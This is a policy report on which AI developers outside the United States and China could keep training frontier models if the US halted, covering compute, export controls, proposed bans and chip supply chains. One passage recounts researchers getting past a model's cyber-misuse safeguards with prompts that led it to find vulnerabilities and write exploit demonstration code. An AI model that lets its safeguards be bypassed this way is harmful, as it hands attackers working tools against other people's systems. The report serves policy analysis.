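# Frontier AI developers outside the United States and China, and which could continue if the US halted

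## What frontier AI development requires, and what a US halt could mean

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at a given date. American and Chinese companies build almost all of them. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Google. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada train and release their own models. The United Arab Emirates, South Korea, Japan and India support national models with public money or publicly funded chips, and Europe plans a joint laboratory.

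Interest in these efforts used to be mostly about industrial policy, and whether a country could have AI that it did not rent from abroad. The question of who could continue if the United States halted arose in 2026, when American legislators introduced bills to halt the most advanced AI development and the heads of the largest American laboratories asked for a slower pace. Chinese companies would presumably catch up first. Whether anyone else could continue depends on what frontier work requires, who supplies it, and what exactly the United States would stop.

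### What counts as frontier

The definition above contains no number, so the bar rises with every stronger model. Legislators need a number, and California's Senate Bill 53, of 2025, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Such operations are usually counted in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The total includes training, which creates a model, but not inference, which runs the finished model for users.

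*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts a country as hosting a frontier developer only if a company headquartered there had trained a model above the California line by 30 July 2026, according to published outside estimates of compute (the computing power of specialised AI chips). It treats France, home to Mistral, and Canada, home to Cohere, as boundary cases because both companies build general-purpose models but fall short of the line.

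That is a useful check on reputation, but it covers only finished runs, and classifying developers by headquarters works poorly for a London laboratory with an American owner. To identify who could continue after a halt, this report defines a frontier-capable developer as an organisation with the staff, compute and money to train a frontier model within about a year. A company could meet this definition without ever having crossed 10^26 FLOP. A company that released an impressive model could still fall short if the quality came from distillation, which means training on the outputs of another developer's stronger model.

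### Reaching the American level, and going beyond it

If the United States halted, a developer abroad could try to match the capability level US developers had reached, or it could try the very different task of surpassing that level and taking the lead.

Once the US halts, the level a latecomer must reach is fixed, and reaching it takes less compute each year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites measurements from 2024 in which the FLOP needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a run that needs 100,000 chips in the year of the halt would need about 33,000 a year later and 11,000 the year after. The rate might well drop once American laboratories stopped contributing new algorithms. But a latecomer can also start from open weights, the learned parameters that some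 developers publish for others to run and modify, and can distil from any American model still on sale.

Developers have much less help in going beyond the current frontier than in catching up to it. They have no stronger model to copy, and the falling cost of old capabilities does not provide the methods for new ones. The leaders got where they are partly by spending far more on each new model. Training compute for the largest runs grew four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), though Epoch has little data on closed models after early 2025. If US developers halted, a successor could scale up more slowly and still be at the frontier, but it would have to do the research itself.

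Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for a worldwide halt, roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped too and nobody enforced the deal elsewhere, they expect the next closest actor to catch up, probably in a couple of years. The second estimate is the relevant one for this report, but it calls for some caution. It is based on benchmark scores from 2025, when the leaders were still publishing, selling access and buying chips alongside everyone else, and it assumes that the follower keeps its suppliers. It also covers only the time needed to catch up, and gives almost no indication of whether the follower could then advance further.

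### Compute, and how long a training run takes

The largest training run with a published compute estimate is that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI put it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in September 2025, five times the California line. No compute estimate exists for the closed models of 2026, whose developers do not release the weights. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration for several of their largest systems. If the fourfold to fivefold trend had continued, the biggest runs of mid-2026 would have used 2 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, but outsiders cannot check this extrapolation. The Grok 4 figure is best read as a minimum for the present frontier.

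How long a run takes follows from one formula:

Training time in seconds = FLOP of the run ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved)

The run's FLOP is the total amount of computation, which grows with the size of the model and the amount of data it processes. The number of chips includes only those working together on this run, not chips serving customers or chips at another site that lacks fast links to this one. FLOP per second per chip is the manufacturer's peak figure, which depends on the precision of the numbers used. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick, reaches 990 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. Other stocks of chips can be expressed in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. The last term is below one because chips wait for memory and for each other, and some fail.

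Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s would deliver about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second, using 8-bit numbers and running at half of peak speed, assumptions they call realistic but optimistic. At that rate, the chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years.

By the same arithmetic, 100,000 H100s running at half of peak speed with 16-bit numbers would need about 117 days for a training run the size of Grok 4's, and 10,000 would need more than three years. Finishing within a year would take about 32,000 chips, or half as many if the whole run used 8-bit numbers. A national cluster of a few thousand chips is therefore far too small for a run on that scale.

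Thirty-two thousand is also too low a threshold, because the formula covers one successful training run and leaves out earlier experiments, abandoned attempts and the computing needed to serve users afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for all purposes at the end of 2025, roughly fifty times as many. Anthropic probably had over a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned roughly five million and Meta 2.3 million, but both companies use many of those chips for advertising, recommendations or cloud customers, and any figure for their AI laboratories alone is a guess. Epoch AI labels these estimates as more tentative than its standard work.

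Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest operating data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. If its mix of chips resembled OpenAI's at the end of 2025, that power would run around 850,000 H100-equivalents, and the site could repeat a training run of Grok 4's estimated size in about two weeks. Newer chips would do it faster.

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Between 12 and 16 million of them were probably running, depending on how long installation takes; Stanford HAI gives 17.1 million. The five American laboratories together used less than half of the running capacity, and other developers, open-weight models and ordinary business software used the rest. The United States controls about three-quarters of frontier compute, according to figures from the banking group MUFG.

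### Money, staff and data

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count made after first-quarter results and reported by Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans again. Epoch AI expects total AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion, around 3 per cent of US national income. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 bill.

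Developers outside the United States and China do not need sums like these to reach a fixed level. Scher and colleagues price sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the 32,000 chips for the one-year run would cost about $1 billion, not including buildings, power and networking. Many governments and a few companies could pay that. Keeping pace with firms that quadruple their compute every year would cost much more. Renting chips is also difficult. Epoch AI notes that their hourly price rose by around 30 per cent in 2026, and that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's older Colossus site, which has some 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2.

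Frontier AI development takes relatively few people. Scher and colleagues count the names credited on six well-known models: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, and between 168 and 199 each for the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimate that the top companies employ around 5,000 research staff worldwide. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a very large compute budget. Both numbers are rough, and contributor lists include people who helped only briefly as well as those who ran the training. But if the two estimates are close, a country could hire a frontier team long before it could build a frontier data centre, and a US halt would put many such people out of work. Even without a halt, the number of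 AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 per cent since 2017, according to Stanford HAI.

Data is probably the smallest obstacle for a newcomer. The leading models learned from tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), much of which anyone can collect from the web. All developers face a shrinking supply of unused good human text, which Epoch AI projects will run out between 2026 and 2032. Stanford HAI sees no definitive evidence that AI-written text can replace it in the first, largest stage of training. Careful data selection helps a good deal. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, matched it on several benchmarks solely by pruning, deduplicating and curating its data. Those benchmarks measure only part of capability, and later models have surpassed Grok 4, but the result suggests that a small developer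 can get closer to an existing level of capability than its chip count implies.

### Counting models by country

Published counts of models by country differ by a factor of two, even when they come from the same database. The table's higher figures come from an MUFG sheet and the lower ones from Stanford HAI, and both credit Epoch AI's list of notable models.

| | MUFG | Stanford HAI |
|---|---|---|
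| Period | Heading gives 2024–25, source note gives 2025 | 2025, from a snapshot of 12 February 2026 |
| Criteria | "Notable" language models, without further explanation | Technical advance, historical significance or high citation |
| United States | 104 | 50 |
| China | 62 | 30 |
| South Korea | 9 | 5 |
| Europe | 6 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 1 |
| France, Canada, Hong Kong | No separate figures | 1 each |

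The most likely explanation is that the bank's figures cover two years. Stanford HAI has 98 notable models for 2024 and 95 for 2025, 193 in all, and the bank's five figures sum to 183. These totals are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. The disagreement matters little here because the proportions barely change. In both columns, the United States has about 1.7 models for each Chinese one, and the rest of the world has roughly a tenth of the total or slightly less.

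Neither column counts frontier models. A small model can be notable for a clever method or for its citations. Four of South Korea's five notable models came from one company's laboratory, LG AI Research. The British figure is also a poor guide to the work done in London, since Stanford HAI assigns DeepMind's research to Google when it ranks organisations, and assigns models to countries by the location of their authors' institutions.

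Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up estimated training FLOP from the same database instead of counting models, and splits a multinational model evenly between its countries. By 7 August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of this compute. The total leaves out every model without a compute estimate. Models from secretive American companies are the most likely to be missing, so the true American share could be larger.

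### Three kinds of halt

"The US halts" can mean several things, and the consequences abroad diverge sharply. The division into three that follows is this reference's own.

A territorial halt would stop frontier training only on US soil. An American company could move its next training run to a data centre abroad, Google DeepMind could continue in London, and a foreign developer would lose only the chips it used in the United States.

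A company-wide halt would also stop American-owned companies, including Google DeepMind, from doing frontier training anywhere in the world. Mistral, Cohere and the state-backed projects could continue, and could still buy American chips.

In a halt with supply controls, the United States also withholds AI chips, cloud services and model access from frontier developers abroad. Those developers are left with the chips they own and whatever they can get from non-American suppliers. It becomes harder for them to distill current American models, and also to surpass those models, because growth requires new chips.

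The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed example of supply controls, although under it China would stop along with the United States. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The treaty would cap further training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP, because nobody can recall released open weights but governments can stop large modifications of them. Owners would have to declare any cluster larger than sixteen H100-equivalents and place it in a monitored facility.

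The ban starts at a five-hundredth of the Grok 4 estimate and below DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so it would stop mid-sized developers everywhere as well as the largest ones. Scher and colleagues set the threshold this low as a safety margin in case algorithms improve. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

Members would by default refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that stayed out. They would by default allow chip sales to one another, which gives a hesitant government a reason to sign. A non-member could still rent chips inside a member state, under monitoring, though the MIRI team suggests that members could cut off cloud rental and model access too. If a non-member kept working towards superintelligence (AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks), members would begin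 with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the work. The MIRI team concedes that the political will for any of this does not exist. It is also confident that a coalition led by Washington and Beijing could bring in or suppress everyone else, but it bases this more on the two countries' power than on any study of the others.

Actual American bills are narrower. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled one on 23 September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives the trigger for the pause as 10^25 operations,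 a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the ban to any "person or entity". The effect on Google DeepMind would depend on whether the pause applied only within the US or also to American companies' work abroad.

An earlier proposal by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez targets supply more directly. It would stop the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law, and would restrict exports of advanced chips to any country without comparable protections. Training in existing American data centres could continue, so the proposal is closer to supply controls without a halt. Countries whose laws met the standard would keep their access to chips, so the burden would fall unevenly on developers abroad.

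Industry leaders have asked for less. In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei followed with a second essay on 30 November, and that Anthropic delayed the main training stage of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while continuing smaller research runs. Amodei wants federal law to require risk assessments before each new training run and to let a regulator block the release of a model that proves too dangerous. Altman and Brockman responded by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans.

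None of this amounts to a halt of any of the three kinds. A six-week delay at one company gives a foreign developer six more weeks to work. The leaders have also made their support for anything bigger conditional on others joining in. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would back a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. If a developer abroad openly carried on, that condition would not be met, and stopping would lose some of its American support.

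President Trump has rejected an AI slowdown outright and treats AI leadership as a contest with China (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills, introduced by early December, that would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. All three would leave frontier training legal for companies that satisfied the regulator.

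A statutory halt would have to survive the president's veto, which takes 67 senators and 290 representatives to override. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so at least eleven Republican senators would have to join them. Wiblin expects majorities in both parties to support a related measure, tighter chip export controls on China.

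## Which chips, clouds and laws the United States controls

AI developers outside the United States and China depend on the United States in three ways. They train mostly on chips designed by American companies, above all Nvidia and to a lesser extent Google, AMD and Amazon. They rent much of their computing power from data centres that American companies own. They are also subject to American export controls, which require a government licence to supply goods, software or technology to foreigners and still apply to chips after they leave the country. If a US halt came with supply controls, the damage to these developers would depend on where their chips are, who runs them and how far US law reaches.

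### Where the chips are and who owns them

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China (including the chips China makes itself) and the remaining 18 per cent in all other countries. Epoch AI derived these shares, published in October 2026, from customs records and domestic production data. If the same shares held for the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025, the rest of the world had about 3.6 million, a little over twice OpenAI's stock at the time.

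Foreign developers cannot count on all the chips outside the United States, because American companies own many of them. The largest owners are the hyperscalers, a handful of very large cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The total American share must be higher, because the other 29 per cent includes xAI and smaller American cloud firms, as well as Chinese companies, foreign governments and every independent developer abroad. The estimate covers chips from five makers and compares them by peak speed, so it is only a rough guide to what each owner can do with them.

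The two large percentages nearly match by coincidence. A Microsoft data centre in Sweden counts only towards the American ownership share, while xAI's cluster in Memphis counts only towards the American location share.

### Why location is not control

A data centre in France is subject to French law, and if an American company runs it, it may also be subject to American law. International law lets a state claim authority over what happens on its territory (the territorial principle) and over its own citizens and companies wherever they act (the nationality principle). A territorial halt would need only the territorial principle, while a company-wide halt would rely on both.

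In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) searched public sources for data-centre projects in 193 countries to see how much computing power abroad the nationality principle might reach. They found 775 existing or planned projects outside the United States, with a total value of about $360 billion. For each project they recorded the operator, meaning the company that ran the site or sold cloud services from it, and excluded companies that only lent money or delivered hardware.

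American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, which accounted for 48 per cent of the total value. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, they operated 27 per cent of the sites, accounting for 56 per cent of the value. Chinese companies accounted for 5 per cent of the total value and almost none of the AI value, though the team warns that public information on China is thin. Domestic operators, which governments usually have in mind when they discuss digital sovereignty, accounted for 11 per cent of the total value and 19 per cent of the AI value.

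The team could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the value. American companies ran three-quarters of the rest. But the unidentified operators may well be mostly local, in which case the American share of the total is closer to 48 per cent. The figures also use money as a proxy for computing power, combine finished and planned sites, and stop in the third quarter of 2024, before some of the largest announcements. They therefore give only a rough idea of scale.

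A legal claim over a data centre also does not guarantee control over it, which Richardson and colleagues point out depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. A host government could order an American operator to keep its machines running for a local developer. The operator would then have to break either the host country's law or US law, and its headquarters, most of its assets and its senior staff are in the United States.

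### How export law reaches chips made abroad

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the US Commerce Department authority over exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. These rules come to apply to a data centre in Europe or Asia in several steps.

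BIS classifies advanced AI chips as 3A090 on its control list, and computers containing them as 4A090. The classification stays the same when a chip changes owners. A licence may be needed to export an item from the United States, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

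Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the leading ones, and many never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule lets the US control these chips anyway. It extends American export regulations to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, and every advanced chip factory uses some of these. Under the version for advanced computing, a foreign-made chip stays under American control even inside a foreign-made server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS has used a related version against individual companies. When it put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries on its blacklist, the Entity List, foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) needed an American licence to supply those companies, according to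 Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

How BIS reviews applications determines whether a licence requirement amounts to a ban. It can presume approval, presume denial or decide case by case, and it can change its approach without changing the requirement. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip sales to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

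BIS can also impose a licence requirement without rulemaking by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and without public notice. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes these letters as a fairly regular tool for restricting semiconductor sales to China, often before a public rule is issued.

Enforcement has been leaky. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China up to the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute, and twenty times the 32,000 H100s needed to repeat Grok 4's estimated training run in a year. Malaysia is one likely route, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A cut-off aimed at a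 European or Korean developer would leak too, though perhaps less, because a smuggled chip is much easier to hide in a large country with a friendly government than in a well-known company's only data centre.

### The diffusion rule and the rules that replaced it

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the closest the United States has come to rationing compute worldwide. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, France, Canada, Japan and South Korea, would have been able to buy chips almost freely. Most other countries, including India and the United Arab Emirates, would have faced national caps and needed special permission for large data centres. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying the chips.

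The rule also put model weights on the control list for the first time, as item 4E091. It covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not open weights. California later used the same threshold. A company that wanted to move such a model to a data centre outside the trusted allies would generally have needed a licence.

The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply. In May 2025, which most accounts give as the end of the rule, BIS announced only that it would not enforce it. BIS formally repealed it on 19 November 2026 as part of a new rule on remote access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The tiers, the caps and the control on weights are gone, and no standing rule now requires a licence specifically for a frontier model's weights. This matters for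 a territorial halt because an American company that wanted to move its unfinished model to a cluster in an allied country would meet no obvious obstacle in the chip rules, unless BIS sent it a letter.

The November rule's main target is Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. BIS (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The licence requirements now look like this:

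| Buyer or destination | Licence for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| France, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and most other allies | None by destination |
| About 40 countries on the older list | Required |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, added in November | Required, unless the buyer or its parent is American and the seller reports monthly |
| United Arab Emirates | Required for most buyers, with approval presumed |
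| Companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country | Required anywhere in the world |
| Data centres anywhere that rent significant compute to those companies | Required, decided case by case |

The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) gives the totals for the older and newer lists. BIS defines "significant" compute as a total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100's TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that TechCrunch arrived at the same number. Running at half of peak speed for a year, 750 H100s would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fortieth of the Grok 4 estimate, so the rule covers rentals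 far smaller than a frontier run would need.

Sellers must check who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre will not provide this information, the law treats the seller as knowing that the sale needs a licence. The requirement also covers customers that train models on behalf of a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The rule changes little for developers in allied countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it good news that they can still buy American chips. But they should worry about how easily BIS could extend the rule. It took effect three days after BIS filed it, with public comments to follow. It includes a procedure for adding countries, and the first five countries on its list include Singapore, a close American partner. If a halt came with supply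 controls, the administration could add the countries of frontier developers to the list, or add the developers themselves to the customers that data centres may not serve. Neither step would obviously need an act of Congress, although the courts might object to using national-security powers on allies.

The United States currently encourages AI exports to friendly countries. President Trump created a programme in July 2025 to sell them packages of American chips, software and models, and participants get faster licence reviews, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Each sale makes the buyer more dependent on American technology, which would make a later cut-off more effective but also more costly to American companies.

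### The June 2026 order

Until 2026, export controls on AI dealt almost entirely with chips. The first attempt to control the use of a finished model came that June and affected both allies and adversaries.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its compute, then got around Fable's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

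Anthropic and the government disagree on how serious this was. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein gives both versions in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reran the tests on several weaker models, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and that all of them could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic was testing a claim made against it, but the government has not published a competing test.

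At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

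Governments lost access along with everyone else. Anthropic had offered Mythos to the European Union in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Lutnick's letter rested on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will obtain an item. Lutnick named China and Russia among the concerns, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he applied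 the requirement to all foreigners, including Canadians, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. He did not use the older control on model weights, which was still formally in force but which his department had promised not to enforce.

Lawyers quickly asked whether answering a foreigner's question is an export. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that most of its members thought BIS lacked it. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a user never sees a model's weights, architecture or code, and BIS's rules exclude a compiled program from deemed exports even though a determined engineer could reconstruct the source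 code from it.

The government can reply that customers can distil a model, so access may eventually give away much of what the weights contain. Rozenshtein adds that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop regulated items such as hacking tools. The distillation argument matters more to developers abroad, because the US government would rely on it if it wanted to stop them from copying American models. But it is legally weak, because it would also turn many ordinary software services into exports. Control over the weights themselves has a firmer legal basis. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for existing law and the order as a whole at least plausible.

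Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, when the government was already softening its position. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the restrictions on Fable and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the first approved group as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, so the allies were still waiting for access. On the same day, another American developer released its newest models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and the government knew who they were.

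Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks itself, work with the government on procedures for future releases and report malicious use, according to 9to5Mac. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

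The episode showed that the United States can cut off worldwide access to an American model in one evening, by private letter and without warning its allies. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that BIS had not needed to consult the State, Defense or Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He added that BIS could restrict a model's spread if its developer ignored the voluntary pre-release reviews that Trump ordered in June, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The legal doubts did not delay the cutoff, because Anthropic complied before arguing its case. Any large American company would probably do the same.

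The episode is much weaker evidence of whether Washington would deliberately cut off its allies and keep them cut off. It targeted a single company that was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and the government reportedly had no plans to treat comparable models the same way. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that the shutdown undermined the effort to sell American AI abroad when other countries were already growing frustrated with American technology. A government that had decided to halt frontier AI would care less about those sales, so 18 days is a poor guide to how long a deliberate cut-off would last.

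The clause on employees may matter most for foreign research. Lutnick's definition of a foreign person included companies not incorporated in the United States. If Google received a similar letter about a model trained in America, most of Google DeepMind's London staff would need licences to work on it, regardless of Britain's relations with the United States. The Commerce Department could therefore start a company-wide halt with a letter, before Congress passed any law.

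For a foreign developer that trains its own models, losing access to Claude or ChatGPT would matter less than losing chips. The developer could no longer distil from those models, and its engineers would lose a coding assistant they may use all day. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude that most states can realistically control how they run and deploy models but cannot train new ones at the leaders' pace. They suggest open-weight models as insurance, and the strongest of those are now Chinese. In July the British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break through. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, reached 28.5. Countries that lost American models would still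 have useful models, though clearly worse ones, at least for this kind of work.

### What the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could withhold

American chips depend on three US allies: the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC makes the leading chips of Nvidia, AMD and Google, mostly in Taiwan, though it has begun to make some in Arizona. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. The American company Micron is the third-largest maker.

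Some of these companies could hurt the United States much faster than others. If TSMC stopped deliveries, the supply of new American chips would run out within months. Losing Korean memory would do damage almost as fast, since AI chips are useless for training large models without it. If the Dutch refused to ship new machines, the damage would come much more slowly, because existing factories could keep making chips for years with the machines they have.

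The best evidence of what such a refusal can do comes from China. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It thinks that figure could be around 1 per cent by 2028 without foreign memory. Washington helped create the memory shortage when it added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 (Holland & Knight, 2024). South Korean companies make most of this memory, and American law already limits where they can sell it.

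The same law limits the three countries' freedom to act against the United States. ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego, and TSMC's factories use American equipment and design software. Under the November rule, a foundry needs a licence to deliver an advanced data-centre chip unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer counts as "authorised". Designers in most allied countries can qualify, but those in Israel cannot, and Holland & Knight expects them to face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. Taiwan and South Korea also depend on American military protection, which both would be reluctant to risk over a foreign developer's chip order.

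A US halt would weaken this leverage further. Threatening to withhold chips works best against a country that is racing to build bigger models. A country that has just stopped frontier training still wants chips to run its existing models, but it can wait longer for them. The Dutch, Taiwanese and Koreans could more plausibly use their position to bargain for exemptions, such as an agreement that American chips keep going to a European or Korean project. They would be less able to replace American supplies. Together they could etch and assemble an advanced chip, but they would still need somebody to design it, write the software that makes it usable, and replace the American tools in the factory, which would take years.

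### What happens to a developer after a cut-off

An AI chip in a company's own building can run without its maker's permission. If American supplies stopped, a cluster in France or Japan would at first keep training models with the same software, and different losses would follow at different speeds.

Foreign developers would lose access to American clouds first. An American provider can close an account in minutes, and Anthropic closed all of its accounts within hours. A developer that rents chips from an American hyperscaler, even in a local data centre, would immediately lose its compute and any data and half-trained models it had not copied elsewhere. If a local company owns and runs the machines, only the supply of new ones would stop.

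Software support would decline more slowly. Installed programs, including CUDA, the software that Nvidia's chips rely on, would keep working, but updates, security fixes and help from Nvidia's engineers would end. Some commercial software needs a new key periodically. BIS clarified its controls on certain software keys in 2024, so suppliers might have to refuse renewals. Much of the software that AI researchers use every day is free and public, and the Export Administration Regulations generally exempt published software. A developer with good engineers could keep using the versions it had for a long time.

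Hardware would wear out last. Chips, memory and network parts fail continually in a large cluster, and without replacements the owner has to take parts from other machines. If, for illustration, 5 per cent of the chips failed beyond repair each year, a cluster of 40,000 H100s would still have about 32,600 after four years, just enough for a year-long run of Grok 4's estimated size. Being unable to expand the cluster would matter more, because the owner could perhaps catch up with a fixed level of capability but probably not surpass it.

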